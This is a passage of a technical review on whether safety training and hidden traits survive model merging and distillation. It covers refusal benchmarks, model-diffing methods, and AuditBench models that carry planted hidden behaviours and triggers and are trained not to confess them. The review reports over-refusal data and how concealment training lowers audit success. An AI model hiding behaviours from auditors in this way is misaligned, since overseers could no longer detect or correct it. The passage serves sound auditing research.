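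The broad misalignment also faded faster than the narrow behaviour the model was trained on. With the harmless adapter at 40% of the mixture, the medical version of Qwen kept 10% of its misalignment on general questions but 37% of its harmful medical answers. A checker who asked only general questions would find little misalignment and miss the dangerous medical advice.

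## Safety training merged with specialist skills

Refusals are easier to measure than personality, because a model either helps with a dangerous request or it doesn't. Developers also have a practical reason to check whether refusals persist after merging. One team may train a model to be safe while others train copies of it for mathematics, code or foreign languages, and merging combines the results without further training.

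He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, built 40 such specialists. They started from two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion. Each came in a pretrained version and an instruction-tuned one, which already behaves as an assistant. They fine-tuned five copies of each version, one each for following instructions, mathematics, code, languages other than English, and safety, using about 350,000 examples for the safety copies. They then merged each set of five with eight methods, one of which has two variants.

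### How the benchmark scores safety

The safety score combines four tests. WildGuardTest, HarmBench and DoAnythingNow count how often a model refuses. The prompts in DoAnythingNow are jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its rules, for instance by telling it to play a character who has none. XSTest mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. According to *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026), a model scores on XSTest by answering the safe prompts and refusing the unsafe ones.

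Only XSTest penalises a model for refusing too much. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the other three tests and 44% on XSTest, for an average of 86%. Only 8 of the 72 merged models in the benchmark scored higher, so a high safety score doesn't by itself show good judgement.

### How much safety the merges kept

The table gives safety scores in percent, each averaged over one Llama and one Gemma model. "Small" models have 2 or 3 billion parameters, and "large" models have 8 or 9 billion.

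| Merging method | Small, pretrained | Small, instruction-tuned | Large, pretrained | Large, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weights | 46 | 83 | 71 | 75 |
| Task arithmetic (scaled sum of task vectors) | 46 | 81 | 67 | 78 |
| TIES | 39 | 85 | 69 | 81 |
| DARE | 42 | 84 | 64 | 75 |
| Consensus (keeps changes that matter to at least two parents) | 55 | 81 | 67 | 78 |
| Fisher merging (averages by each weight's importance to each parent) | 47 | 81 | 79 | 80 |
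| RegMean (matches the parents' activations) | 64 | 86 | 76 | 81 |
| Localize-and-Stitch (keeps each parent's largest changes) | 51 | 82 | 74 | 80 |
| Localize-and-Stitch (finds each parent's key weights by training) | 52 | 81 | 68 | 81 |

The merging method matters most for the small pretrained models. Fisher merging gave a safety score of 35% and RegMean gave 72% with the same five Llama 3.2 3B parent models.

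He et al. also calculate the share of the specialists' own scores that each merge kept, averaged over all five skills. This share was 57% to 81% for the small pretrained models, 79% to 93% for the large pretrained ones, and at least 84% for the instruction-tuned ones.

Merging weakened safety more than most other skills. In *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging*, Tung, Kim and colleagues (2026) re-merged three of MergeBench's sets of specialists using seven methods. On average, the merged models scored 16.8 points below the best specialist on safety, compared with 9.5 on code, 9.1 on mathematics and 2.3 on languages. Only instruction-following dropped more, by 23.0 points. The merged models averaged about 64% on safety, roughly four fifths of the best specialists' implied score of about 81%.

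Instruction-tuned models did much better than pretrained ones, particularly at the small sizes. He et al. found the same pattern across all five skills together, and suggest that longer shared training leaves the specialists closer together, which makes merging more effective. But an instruction-tuned model has usually learned to refuse some requests before anyone trains it into a safety specialist, so the child's refusals may come from the base model.

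*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence that a merged model can refuse harmful requests without a safety specialist among its parents. It includes results for all ten pairs of five Gemma 2 2B specialists, whose skills appear to match MergeBench's. Every pair refused between 80% and 84% of the time on WildGuardTest and between 81% and 88% on HarmBench. Each specialist belongs to only four of the ten pairs, so at least six merges refused about as often without the safety specialist. To test whether a merged model's refusals came from the safety specialist, a checker can merge the other parents without it and compare the two merged models. The second merge serves the same purpose as a reference student in distillation.

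### Adding changes and choosing between them

Task arithmetic scales all the parents' task vectors by the same strength. He et al. tried ten strengths from 0.1 to 1 and chose between them using separate validation tasks. With five parents, a strength of 0.2 gives the plain average.

Choosing between merged models by their mean score can lead a developer to pick a less safe one. For the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, the mean score over the five skills was 46.6% with plain averaging and 48.7% with task arithmetic. Most of the improvement came from instruction-following, which rose from 8.3% to 31.2%, while safety fell from 71.0% to 59.0%.

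TIES, one of the methods that Sun and colleagues used to combine personality vectors, tries to stop the parents' changes from cancelling each other. In full, it has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest changes (10% to 30% of them in MergeBench) and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining positive changes and the remaining negative changes. The sign with the larger total wins.
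3. Average the changes that have the winning sign, ignore the others, and add the result to the base model at a chosen strength.

The following invented example has three weights and three parents, and trimming keeps each parent's two largest changes. The last two columns show the change to the base model at full strength.

| Weight | Safety parent | Mathematics parent | Code parent | Plain addition | TIES |
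|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | +2.5 |
| B | −3 | +1 (trimmed) | +4 | +2 | +4 |
| C | +1 (trimmed) | +5 | +1 (trimmed) | +7 | +5 |

TIES deletes everything the safety parent contributed. The safety parent has the largest single change to weight A, but the other two parents' changes add up to +5 and outweigh it. For weight B, the code parent's change is larger than the safety parent's. Trimming removes the safety parent's change to weight C. With plain addition, the safety parent still lowers the total change to A from +5 to +1.

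TIES favours large changes, so it can also help preserve safety training. In MergeBench, the TIES merge for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B scored 94.5% on safety, compared with 84.6% for the plain average. For the pretrained Gemma 2 2B, TIES scored lower than the plain average, at 38.4% compared with 52.4%.

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the changes directly. They merged two fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma 3 model. One had learned from about 9,000 examples to grade how harmful medical prompts are on a four-level scale, and the other from about 262,000 examples to refuse jailbreaks. The table gives their results in percent.

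| Model | Grades harm correctly | Refuses jailbreaks | Answers harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusing parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Average of the two | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| TIES merge with DARE | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept most of the refusals but almost none of the ability to grade harm. They also inherited the refusal-trained parent's tendency to refuse harmless prompts, and refused 19% to 27% of them, compared with 7% for the base model. The parent trained to grade harm had a near-zero refusal rate, but this probably doesn't mean it would have helped with the requests, since it had learned to reply with a grade.

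The refusing parent's changes were four to five times as large as the grading parent's in every layer, and the merge kept its sign in 73.5% of the conflicts. Size doesn't fully explain the result, though. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing parent on only 9,000 examples, its changes were smaller, but the TIES merge still graded only 0.4% of prompts correctly. The merge with DARE graded 20.0% correctly but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks.

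### Does one bad parent spoil the child?

In the 2024 paper *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues warned that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the merged model unsafe, according to a summary by Choudhary and colleagues.

Later results don't support the title as a general rule. When Zhou and Rodolà merged a misaligned adapter in equal parts with a harmless one, almost all of the broad misalignment disappeared. Harmless parents can also produce a less safe model. In MergeBench, none of the parents had learned to be harmful, yet the merges lost about a fifth of the safety specialists' score.

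Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task often weakens its refusals, as happened in several of the distillation experiments, but merging can repair this loss of safety. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) merged the fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning, and report that this preserved the original safety and still improved performance on the new task. The simplest form of this merge, a weighted average, applies only part of the change from fine-tuning to the original model. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers, and reports much less harmful behaviour with little or no loss of skill in mathematics and medical questions.

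To isolate the effect of an unsafe parent, researchers have to compare it with a harmless parent under the same conditions. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) makes this comparison with 120 merged models. Each combines one of three base models with either a harmless mathematics adapter or a model without its usual refusals, using one of four merging methods at one of five strengths. The benchmark also attacks some of the merged models with an automated search for text that makes that particular model comply. A merged model could refuse every harmful request on a fixed list and still comply under an attack tailored to it.

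### Do behaviour and internals rank merges alike?

Testing behaviour is slow when there are many merging methods and strengths to compare, so a quicker test of the models' internals would help if it could identify the good merges. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, compared the two kinds of test on merges of Qwen2.5 7B models. They merged the instruction-tuned version with a mathematics version and, separately, with a coding version, using five methods for each pair.

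Standard tests of reasoning and knowledge measured the models' behaviour. More than 160 probing tasks examined their internals, using probes trained on the last layer's activations to detect linguistic properties such as word and sentence structure.

In both kinds of test, simple methods generally did better than complicated ones. The best behaviour came from SLERP, which moves from one parent's weights to the other's along an arc instead of a straight line. TIES, with or without DARE, often did worse than both parents. The methods ranked in the same order on the probes, but with smaller differences between them.

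The best merges usually performed between their two parents on the behavioural tests, but their activations often contained more information about word and sentence structure than either parent's. The strongest correlations between the behavioural and probe results were only 0.14 to 0.33, which could easily be due to chance with ten merges and a few parents to compare. Good results on these probes therefore do little to predict how a merge will behave.

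Probes for harmful requests might still do better, because Sigrist and Waldis tested grammar and other linguistic knowledge rather than safety. A probe also detects only whether information is present, not whether the model uses it, so a merged model could represent a request as dangerous and answer it anyway.

Choudhary and colleagues found a similar gap in a safety-related skill, grading prompts. They identified the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that each model needed for its task. The merged models still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads that the grading parent model had needed, but none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly. Merging had changed the weights of those heads enough to ruin the skill.

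### What to test on the child

A merged model may be unsafe even if all its parent models pass safety tests, because averaging weights can remove a tendency that all the parents share. A direct check is to collect harmful prompts that every parent refuses and count how many the merged model answers.

Results from different safety tests should stay separate because an average can hide a serious weakness. The table breaks down the safety scores, in percent, for two of the instruction-tuned models that Tung and colleagues merged.

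| Model and method | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DoAnythingNow | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, average | 74.7 | 81.0 | 56.7 | 83.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, task arithmetic | 67.6 | 60.9 | 31.3 | 87.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, TIES | 76.0 | 76.7 | 55.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average | 82.4 | 76.5 | 74.3 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, task arithmetic | 77.3 | 76.6 | 55.0 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TIES | 80.7 | 75.8 | 71.0 | 84.2 |

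For both models, task arithmetic gives the best XSTest score of the three methods but by far the worst resistance to jailbreaks. Someone who tested only with XSTest would therefore choose the merge most vulnerable to jailbreaks.

Repairing a merged model can also improve safety on average while making it worse in one respect. Tung and colleagues' method measures which skills a merge has lost and adds back some of the largest weight changes from the matching specialists. It raised the average safety score of all 21 merges tested. But for the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B, six of the seven merges refused fewer jailbreaks after the repair.

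Over-refusal should also be reported separately. XSTest combines refusals of safe prompts and answers to unsafe ones in one number, so a merged model that becomes too strict on some prompts and too lax on others can keep the same score. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes models fine-tuned only on refusals, which refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts but also 19% to 99% of harmless ones, depending on the model and the type of harm. Such a parent would score very well on HarmBench but could make the child refuse too many harmless prompts to be useful.

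Newly added skills need their own safety tests. MergeBench tests languages with exam questions and safety with English prompts, so a child that refuses a request in English but fulfils it in French could score well on both. Testers should therefore pose the same harmful requests in every language the child has gained, as programming tasks, and inside longer technical problems. The child may also be able to do things its parents could not. If the safety parent writes poor code, its answer to a request for malware might be harmless even when it fails to refuse. After a merge with a coding specialist, the same failure could produce working malware.

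## Comparing the internals of parent and child models

A behavioural test can only find traits that its designer thought to test for. Model diffing, which compares the internals of two models, may reveal differences that nobody expected, because a checker can run both models on the same ordinary text and look for where their computations diverge. Most versions require access to the weights, and someone still has to work out how the differences relate to behaviour.

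### Activation differences on unrelated text

At every token and in every layer, a model computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared these numbers before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in a middle layer:

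δ = average of (fine-tuned model's activations − base model's activations)

A model fine-tuned only on documents about baking cakes has a slight bias towards cakes even when processing unrelated text. When the differences between this model and its parent are averaged over many texts, those that vary from text to text tend to cancel out, but the constant bias remains.

Minder and colleagues used two techniques to interpret δ, Patchscope and steering. Patchscope inserts δ in place of a word in a prompt that leads the model to repeat that word, and records which words the model then predicts. They tried both techniques on a Qwen model that had learned a preference for cats from number lists. Patchscope's top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered the model with a multiple of δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat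 coffee".

The researchers tested 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known behaviour. Most had learned false facts, and others gave harmful advice or hid a secret word. At the most informative token position, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 words were related to the training, depending on the model and the type of behaviour. With these results, an AI agent identified the broad subject of training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with them.

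The method also worked when Minder and colleagues compared models trained on false facts with the pretrained model from before chat training, which helps a checker who has only the pretrained version. The models also differed because of chat training, but the false facts dominated the results. A narrow final stage of training can therefore mask the effects of earlier, broader stages.

### Diff Mining

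Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' predictions instead of their activations. They use logits, the raw scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities. For a token v that might follow a text x, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = fine-tuned model's score for v − base model's score for v

The following made-up scores are for words that might follow "The train arrived".

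| Next word | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| at | 9.0 | 9.1 | +0.1 |
| late | 8.0 | 7.9 | −0.1 |
| cake | 1.0 | 4.0 | +3.0 |

If these were the only three words, the probability of "cake" would have risen from about 0.02% to 0.5%. The fine-tuned model would still almost never write it, but "cake" has by far the largest difference. With the recommended settings, Diff Mining lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 web texts, then counts how many lists each token appears in. A token whose score rose by chance appears in a few lists, while one connected to the training tends to appear in many.

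For the cat-loving Qwen model, "cats" was on the list at 11.7% of positions, more than any other token, and "kitten" was on it at 9.9%. Some fragments of computer code appeared almost as often, so the results include some noise. Kocher and colleagues also tried a mathematics-loving model, made with the character training of Maiya and colleagues. For that model, "mathematics" was on the list at 79.5% of positions, along with its equivalents in several other languages.

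A harder case was a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about which answers AI scoring systems prefer, and then to hide them. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of these beliefs. They included "chocolate", from the belief that the systems prefer recipes containing it, and "Kotlin", from the belief that the systems penalise a certain feature of that programming language. These words reveal a belief's subject but not whether the belief is about a reward or a penalty. Students of cat-loving and cat-hating teachers might likewise both show a rise in "cat".

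The choice of text also affects which words rank highest. One of the false beliefs was that the scoring systems prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. Colour words rose to the top of the list when Kocher and colleagues switched from ordinary web text to multilingual text.

Diff Mining needs both models' scores for every token in the vocabulary, which companies often do not provide. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens. A checker can therefore compare a student with its base model, but usually not with a teacher from another model family.

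### Training a model to describe its own change

A list of words leaves the checker to guess what the model learned about them. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, try to get a full answer from the model itself, with a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning:

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of one base model, each on a different known topic.
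2. Attach the same new adapter to every copy and train only the adapter, so that each copy names its own topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?"
3. Attach the finished adapter to a copy that played no part in its training, and ask the same question.

For copies M₁ to Mₙ with correct answers y₁ to yₙ to the question q, the training minimises

loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ with the adapter)

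In the main experiment, each of 4,760 copies had a hidden topic and a secret trigger. For example, one copy worked basketball into its answers when a message began with "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise answered normally. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100, with another model grading the answers from 1 to 5. The adapter for Qwen3 4B scored 4.76, while a language model guessing the topic from each copy's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did nearly as well on copies whose trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

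The method reveals much less about when a hidden behaviour appears. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to report the trigger instead of the topic, and it failed on all 100 test copies for each of five base models. A checker might therefore learn that a child has a trait without learning the conditions under which it appears, although fidelity involves both.

An adapter also works only for the kind of change it was trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on copies of Qwen3 4B that had learned a news story, while an adapter trained for news stories scored 4.22. Goel and colleagues expect larger and more varied training sets to help. For now, a checker needs thousands of labelled examples of the kind of change they want to detect, so they must already know roughly what to look for.

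### Crosscoders for small changes

Activations are hard to interpret partly because a model represents far more concepts than there are numbers in each activation. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by learning a large set of directions, called features, so that almost any activation can be written as a sum of just a few of them. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a writing style.

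A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature i has a single strength zᵢ on a given text, but a separate direction in each model:

base model's activations ≈ Σ zᵢaᵢ

fine-tuned model's activations ≈ Σ zᵢbᵢ

The lengths of the two directions show which model uses the feature:

R = ‖b‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖)

A value of 0.5 means both models use it equally, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model.

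Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. A shared feature reduces the error in both models at once, while a small change in one of them hardly affects the total. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term for the difference between the models' activations:

‖ (fine-tuned − base) − Σ zᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ) ‖²

They reserve a fifth of the dictionary for shared features and leave those out of this sum, so the other features have to account for the difference. Part of the training text is the two models' answers to general prompts, which adds passages where the models behave differently.

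Kassem and colleagues found a relevant feature in all ten of their model organisms, while the best earlier crosscoder found one in six. They counted a feature as relevant only if steering with it changed the planted behaviour and the texts that most activated it related to that behaviour. One organism had learned false facts about baking. Its base model correctly rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but accepted it when the researchers strengthened the relevant feature.

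They also tested models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. Strengthening the relevant feature made the aligned base model misaligned. Weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment, but this effect was smaller.

These directions therefore already have an effect in the base model, and fine-tuning may mostly make the model use them more. Successfully steering a child model with such a feature doesn't show that the feature came from the parent. Measuring how active the feature is in each model without steering is more informative.

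The cat-loving model gave the weakest results. Steering had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts. After the researchers weakened the feature, the model answered that it had no favourite animal. But strengthening the feature in the base model produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats, so the feature seems to be broader than a preference for cats.

To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues ran the method on two identical copies of Llama. Every feature had an R between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out. Comparing the base model with a reference student would be a harder test, because identical models have no differences to misinterpret.

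### A Communist Party feature in DeepSeek's student

A teacher and student often come from different model families. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, adapt the method to models with different architectures. Because such models can divide text into tokens differently, the researchers first match up corresponding stretches of text. They also reserve 5% of the dictionary for each model. A reserved feature has length zero in the other model, so training cannot turn it into a shared one.

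Researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The last is a student model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen's pretrained 8B model on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1-0528.

In both comparisons, the part of the dictionary reserved for the Chinese model contained a feature for Chinese Communist Party positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced something like propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature, and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. The DeepSeek student's feature worked similarly.

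Several further tests support this interpretation:

- Claude rated Qwen's answers to 30 prompts at different steering strengths. Agreement with the party's positions rose and fell with the strength. Steering Llama with the same feature had almost no effect.
- When the researchers strengthened the feature on controversial questions about other countries, the model began to talk about the Communist Party. The feature is therefore not a general one for propaganda.
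- The feature appeared in all five dictionaries that the researchers trained for Llama and Qwen. A Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four.
- A simple linear map between the two models' activations could not reproduce the feature's effect in the other model. This held in both comparisons.

These results are good evidence that both Chinese models have such a direction and that it affects what they write about China, but they don't show that the DeepSeek student got it from R1-0528. Qwen's pretrained model may already have had the direction and passed it on to both Qwen3-8B and the student. Or Qwen3-8B may have acquired it in Qwen's own chat training, while the student acquired it from R1-0528. R1-0528 may also have strengthened a direction the student already had.

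The comparisons cannot distinguish between these explanations, because Llama and GPT-OSS are not related to either Chinese model. A feature that GPT-OSS lacks could be present in every Qwen model. If the researchers had compared the student with Qwen3-8B directly, the feature might have been classed as shared and gone unnoticed. The two features also come from separate dictionaries, so they may not be the same direction even though they have the same label. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from.

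Tracing the source would require the pretrained Qwen model and a reference student trained the same way, but by a version of R1-0528 without the censorship. The table shows how active the feature should be in each unsteered model under three simple explanations.

| Source of the feature | Pretrained Qwen | DeepSeek's student | Reference student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's pretraining | High | High | High |
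| R1-0528's censorship | Low | High | Low |
| Reasoning training in general | Low | High | High |

If the feature came partly from pretraining and partly from the teacher, all three models would have it, and it would be strongest in DeepSeek's student. Matched questions about China and other countries, like those CTGT used, could then show whether the models' answers differ in the same way as their features. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can work poorly for comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version. Kassem and colleagues designed theirs for such pairs, but tested it only on narrow fine-tuning.

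The comparison with GPT-OSS also unexpectedly turned up a feature that controls refusals over copyright. When the researchers strengthened it, GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. Weakening it stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted texts, although the text it produced was mostly made up.

Such discoveries take a lot of sorting. The part of the dictionary reserved for the DeepSeek student held 6,533 features, of which 5,376 were interpretable. The researchers had Claude pick out the ones that seemed important, which left 185. They present only one of these, the Communist Party feature, as a main finding. They say most features that appear specific to one model don't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the method is best for finding leads to test.

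### Probes that still work after distillation

Another way to compare parent and child is to build a detector for the parent and see whether it works on the child. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this with probes for harmful requests. A probe gives each prompt a score,

score = w · x + b

where x is the model's activations, averaged over the end of the prompt, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with the 450 prompts of XSTest, where harmless and dangerous requests share the same alarming words. He then applied them, unchanged, to the students of R1 that DeepSeek had built on these base models.

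The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows how far distillation rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

| Base model | Probe on the base model | Same probe on R1's student | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° |
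| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° |

The probes worked about as well on the students. They also did much better than a classifier that saw only the text of the prompts, which scored 0.728. The rotation was not specific to safety, since directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

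A probe can still work after such a rotation because it responds only to movement along w. Suppose w = (1, 0), and the difference between an average unsafe and an average safe prompt is (2, 0) in the base model and (2, 1.2) in the student. The direction has turned by about 31°, but the two prompts' scores still differ by 2. In a simple model where rotation alone weakens a probe, a 30° turn would leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. Tsatsos's probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation, and in every family this was more than the angle predicted. The angle between parent and child directions is therefore a poor guide to whether the child has kept what a probe detects.

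The probes did worse on prompts from OR-Bench, another set of toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. On the base models they scored between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. For Llama, the probe's advantage over the classifier was small enough to be due to chance. Scores again changed little from base model to student, by between −0.015 and +0.042.

At their default threshold, the base models' probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they seem to respond partly to how alarming a request sounds. When applied to the student models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these harmless prompts. The AUC hardly changed because it measures only how the prompts rank. A checker who reuses a parent's probe on its child therefore has to set a new threshold.

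A probe that works on a student without being retrained suggests that the student kept some of its base model's way of distinguishing harmful requests. As with merged models, this doesn't show that the student acts on the distinction, and Tsatsos did not measure behaviour. Yamaguchi and colleagues appear to have tested the same Llama student of R1, and in their tests its refusals depended on the first sentence of its reasoning.

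### Does this work beyond narrow fine-tuning?

The strongest results in this field come from models trained on a single subject, whose internals may be unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest that the traces this training leaves are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant bias towards cakes reduces the model's error on all of them.

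To test this, they removed the lean by replacing, at every token, the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the base model's value. The models then predicted their training documents less well, as expected if the lean had helped with those documents. The Qwen and Llama models also became better at predicting ordinary web text, where the lean had hurt their predictions. The result for Gemma on web text was unclear, because replacing any direction in that model did some damage.

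Diluting the training data weakened the traces. Minder and colleagues started with 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding 4,000 unrelated web texts made the traces noticeably fainter, and after adding 40,000, the AI agent could generally identify no more than the broad subject. The traces faded partly because the models, particularly the small Llama model, had learned the false facts less well. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining did better than activation differences at every level of dilution, up to twice as much web text as false-fact text, but they compared the methods on only one small Qwen model.

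Broad training leaves even fewer traces, and Minder and colleagues found few or none after general chat training. Kocher and colleagues tried Diff Mining on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the top words included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Okay" and "Alright". These words correctly reflect that the student had learned to reason aloud as R1 does, but they reveal nothing about R1's values. The change in style could also hide any values that did carry over.

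Broad training can also raise words it didn't teach the model to favour. When Kocher and colleagues mixed more web text into the training data, pornographic words often rose. They suggest that the web text contained some of this language and that the extra training partly undid the model's earlier training to avoid it.

The remedy may be to compare the student with a reference student instead of the base model. Both students would have learned to write "Hmm", so the habit would mostly cancel out, and what remained would be more likely to come from the teacher's trait. Diff Mining would then calculate

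Δ(v, x) = student's score for v − reference student's score for v

Two students that start from the same base model normally use the same tokens, so this would work even when the teacher comes from another family. The students of Tang and Yen's opposed teachers would make a good test, because they learned an attitude to harm from thousands of varied and correct answers. The trace could still be too faint to read, or too spread out to describe in a few words.

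Merging gives the checker an advantage, because the parents are usually available and each parent's trace can be measured beforehand. If the changes to the weights are small, their effects on the activations approximately add up:

merged model's δ ≈ λ₁δ₁ + λ₂δ₂

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the parents' average differences from their shared base, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the scales used in the merge. The checker can look for a known direction at a predicted strength instead of searching for an unknown one. In a plain average of five parents, each parent's trace should have about a fifth of its original strength. A large deviation would suggest that the parents' changes interfere with each other.

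But the trace and the behaviour can shrink by different amounts. When Zhou and Rodolà merged a misaligned adapter in equal parts with a harmless one, only about 1% of the broad misalignment remained, whereas this approximation predicts that about half of the trace would remain. A checker who finds a parent's trace in a merged model still has to test whether the model also has the parent's behaviour.

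## Tests on models with planted behaviours

When a check finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the model is fine or the check is weak. Researchers therefore test their methods on model organisms, which are models with a planted behaviour, so that they know what the check should find. Several diffing tools did well on models that had learned about a single subject. A harder test uses behaviours that appear only in some situations, models trained not to reveal them, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

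### The AuditBench models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The models all play PRISM-4, an assistant from an invented company. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others depend on the subject or the user. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

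The team planted each behaviour in two ways. For transcript distillation, they had Claude Sonnet play PRISM-4 with the behaviour described in its system prompt, then trained Llama on 3,000 of the resulting conversations and 3,000 ordinary ones. For synthetic document training, they trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The transcript models are therefore distilled students of the prompted Claude.

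After this training, the models often admitted their behaviour when asked. To prevent this, the team had an automated attacker draw out confessions and another model rewrite the replies without them. The team then trained one version of each model on the rewritten replies with ordinary fine-tuning (SFT) and another with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write. The KTO models confessed less. The secrecy training produced a second adapter, which the team added to the first, so every finished model is also a small merge. All 56 models still showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

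The auditor is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the model, and after writing 25,000 tokens it lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeds if another model judges that any of the ten is right. This scoring is generous, because an audit can succeed with nine wrong guesses. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

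Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with ordinary chat alone, and 16 more with each of 12 extra tools:

- Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then has to continue.
- User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion has the model continue raw text outside any conversation.
- Petri, an automated auditing program, supplies summaries of long conversations that it designed to provoke bad behaviour.
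- Five white-box tools read or change the model's activations. They include sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

Prefilling, user sampling and text completion each also have a scaffolded version, in which another model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once and the agent reads all the results. The table shows the share of audits that succeeded across all 56 models.

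| Added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain versions of these three tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent's success depended about as much on how the model had learned its behaviour as on the tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of document-trained models with SFT, but in only 22.2% of audits of transcript models with KTO. With scaffolded text completion, it found the behaviour in more than 80% of audits of the document-trained models, but the tool's overall average implies a success rate of only about 31% on the transcript models. A model that has learned from 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 may reproduce parts of them when it continues raw text,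 whereas a distilled student was not trained on such documents.

On the transcript models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with SFT, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with KTO. Results from auditing a distilled student should be closer to those for the transcript models.

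### The gap between a tool and its user

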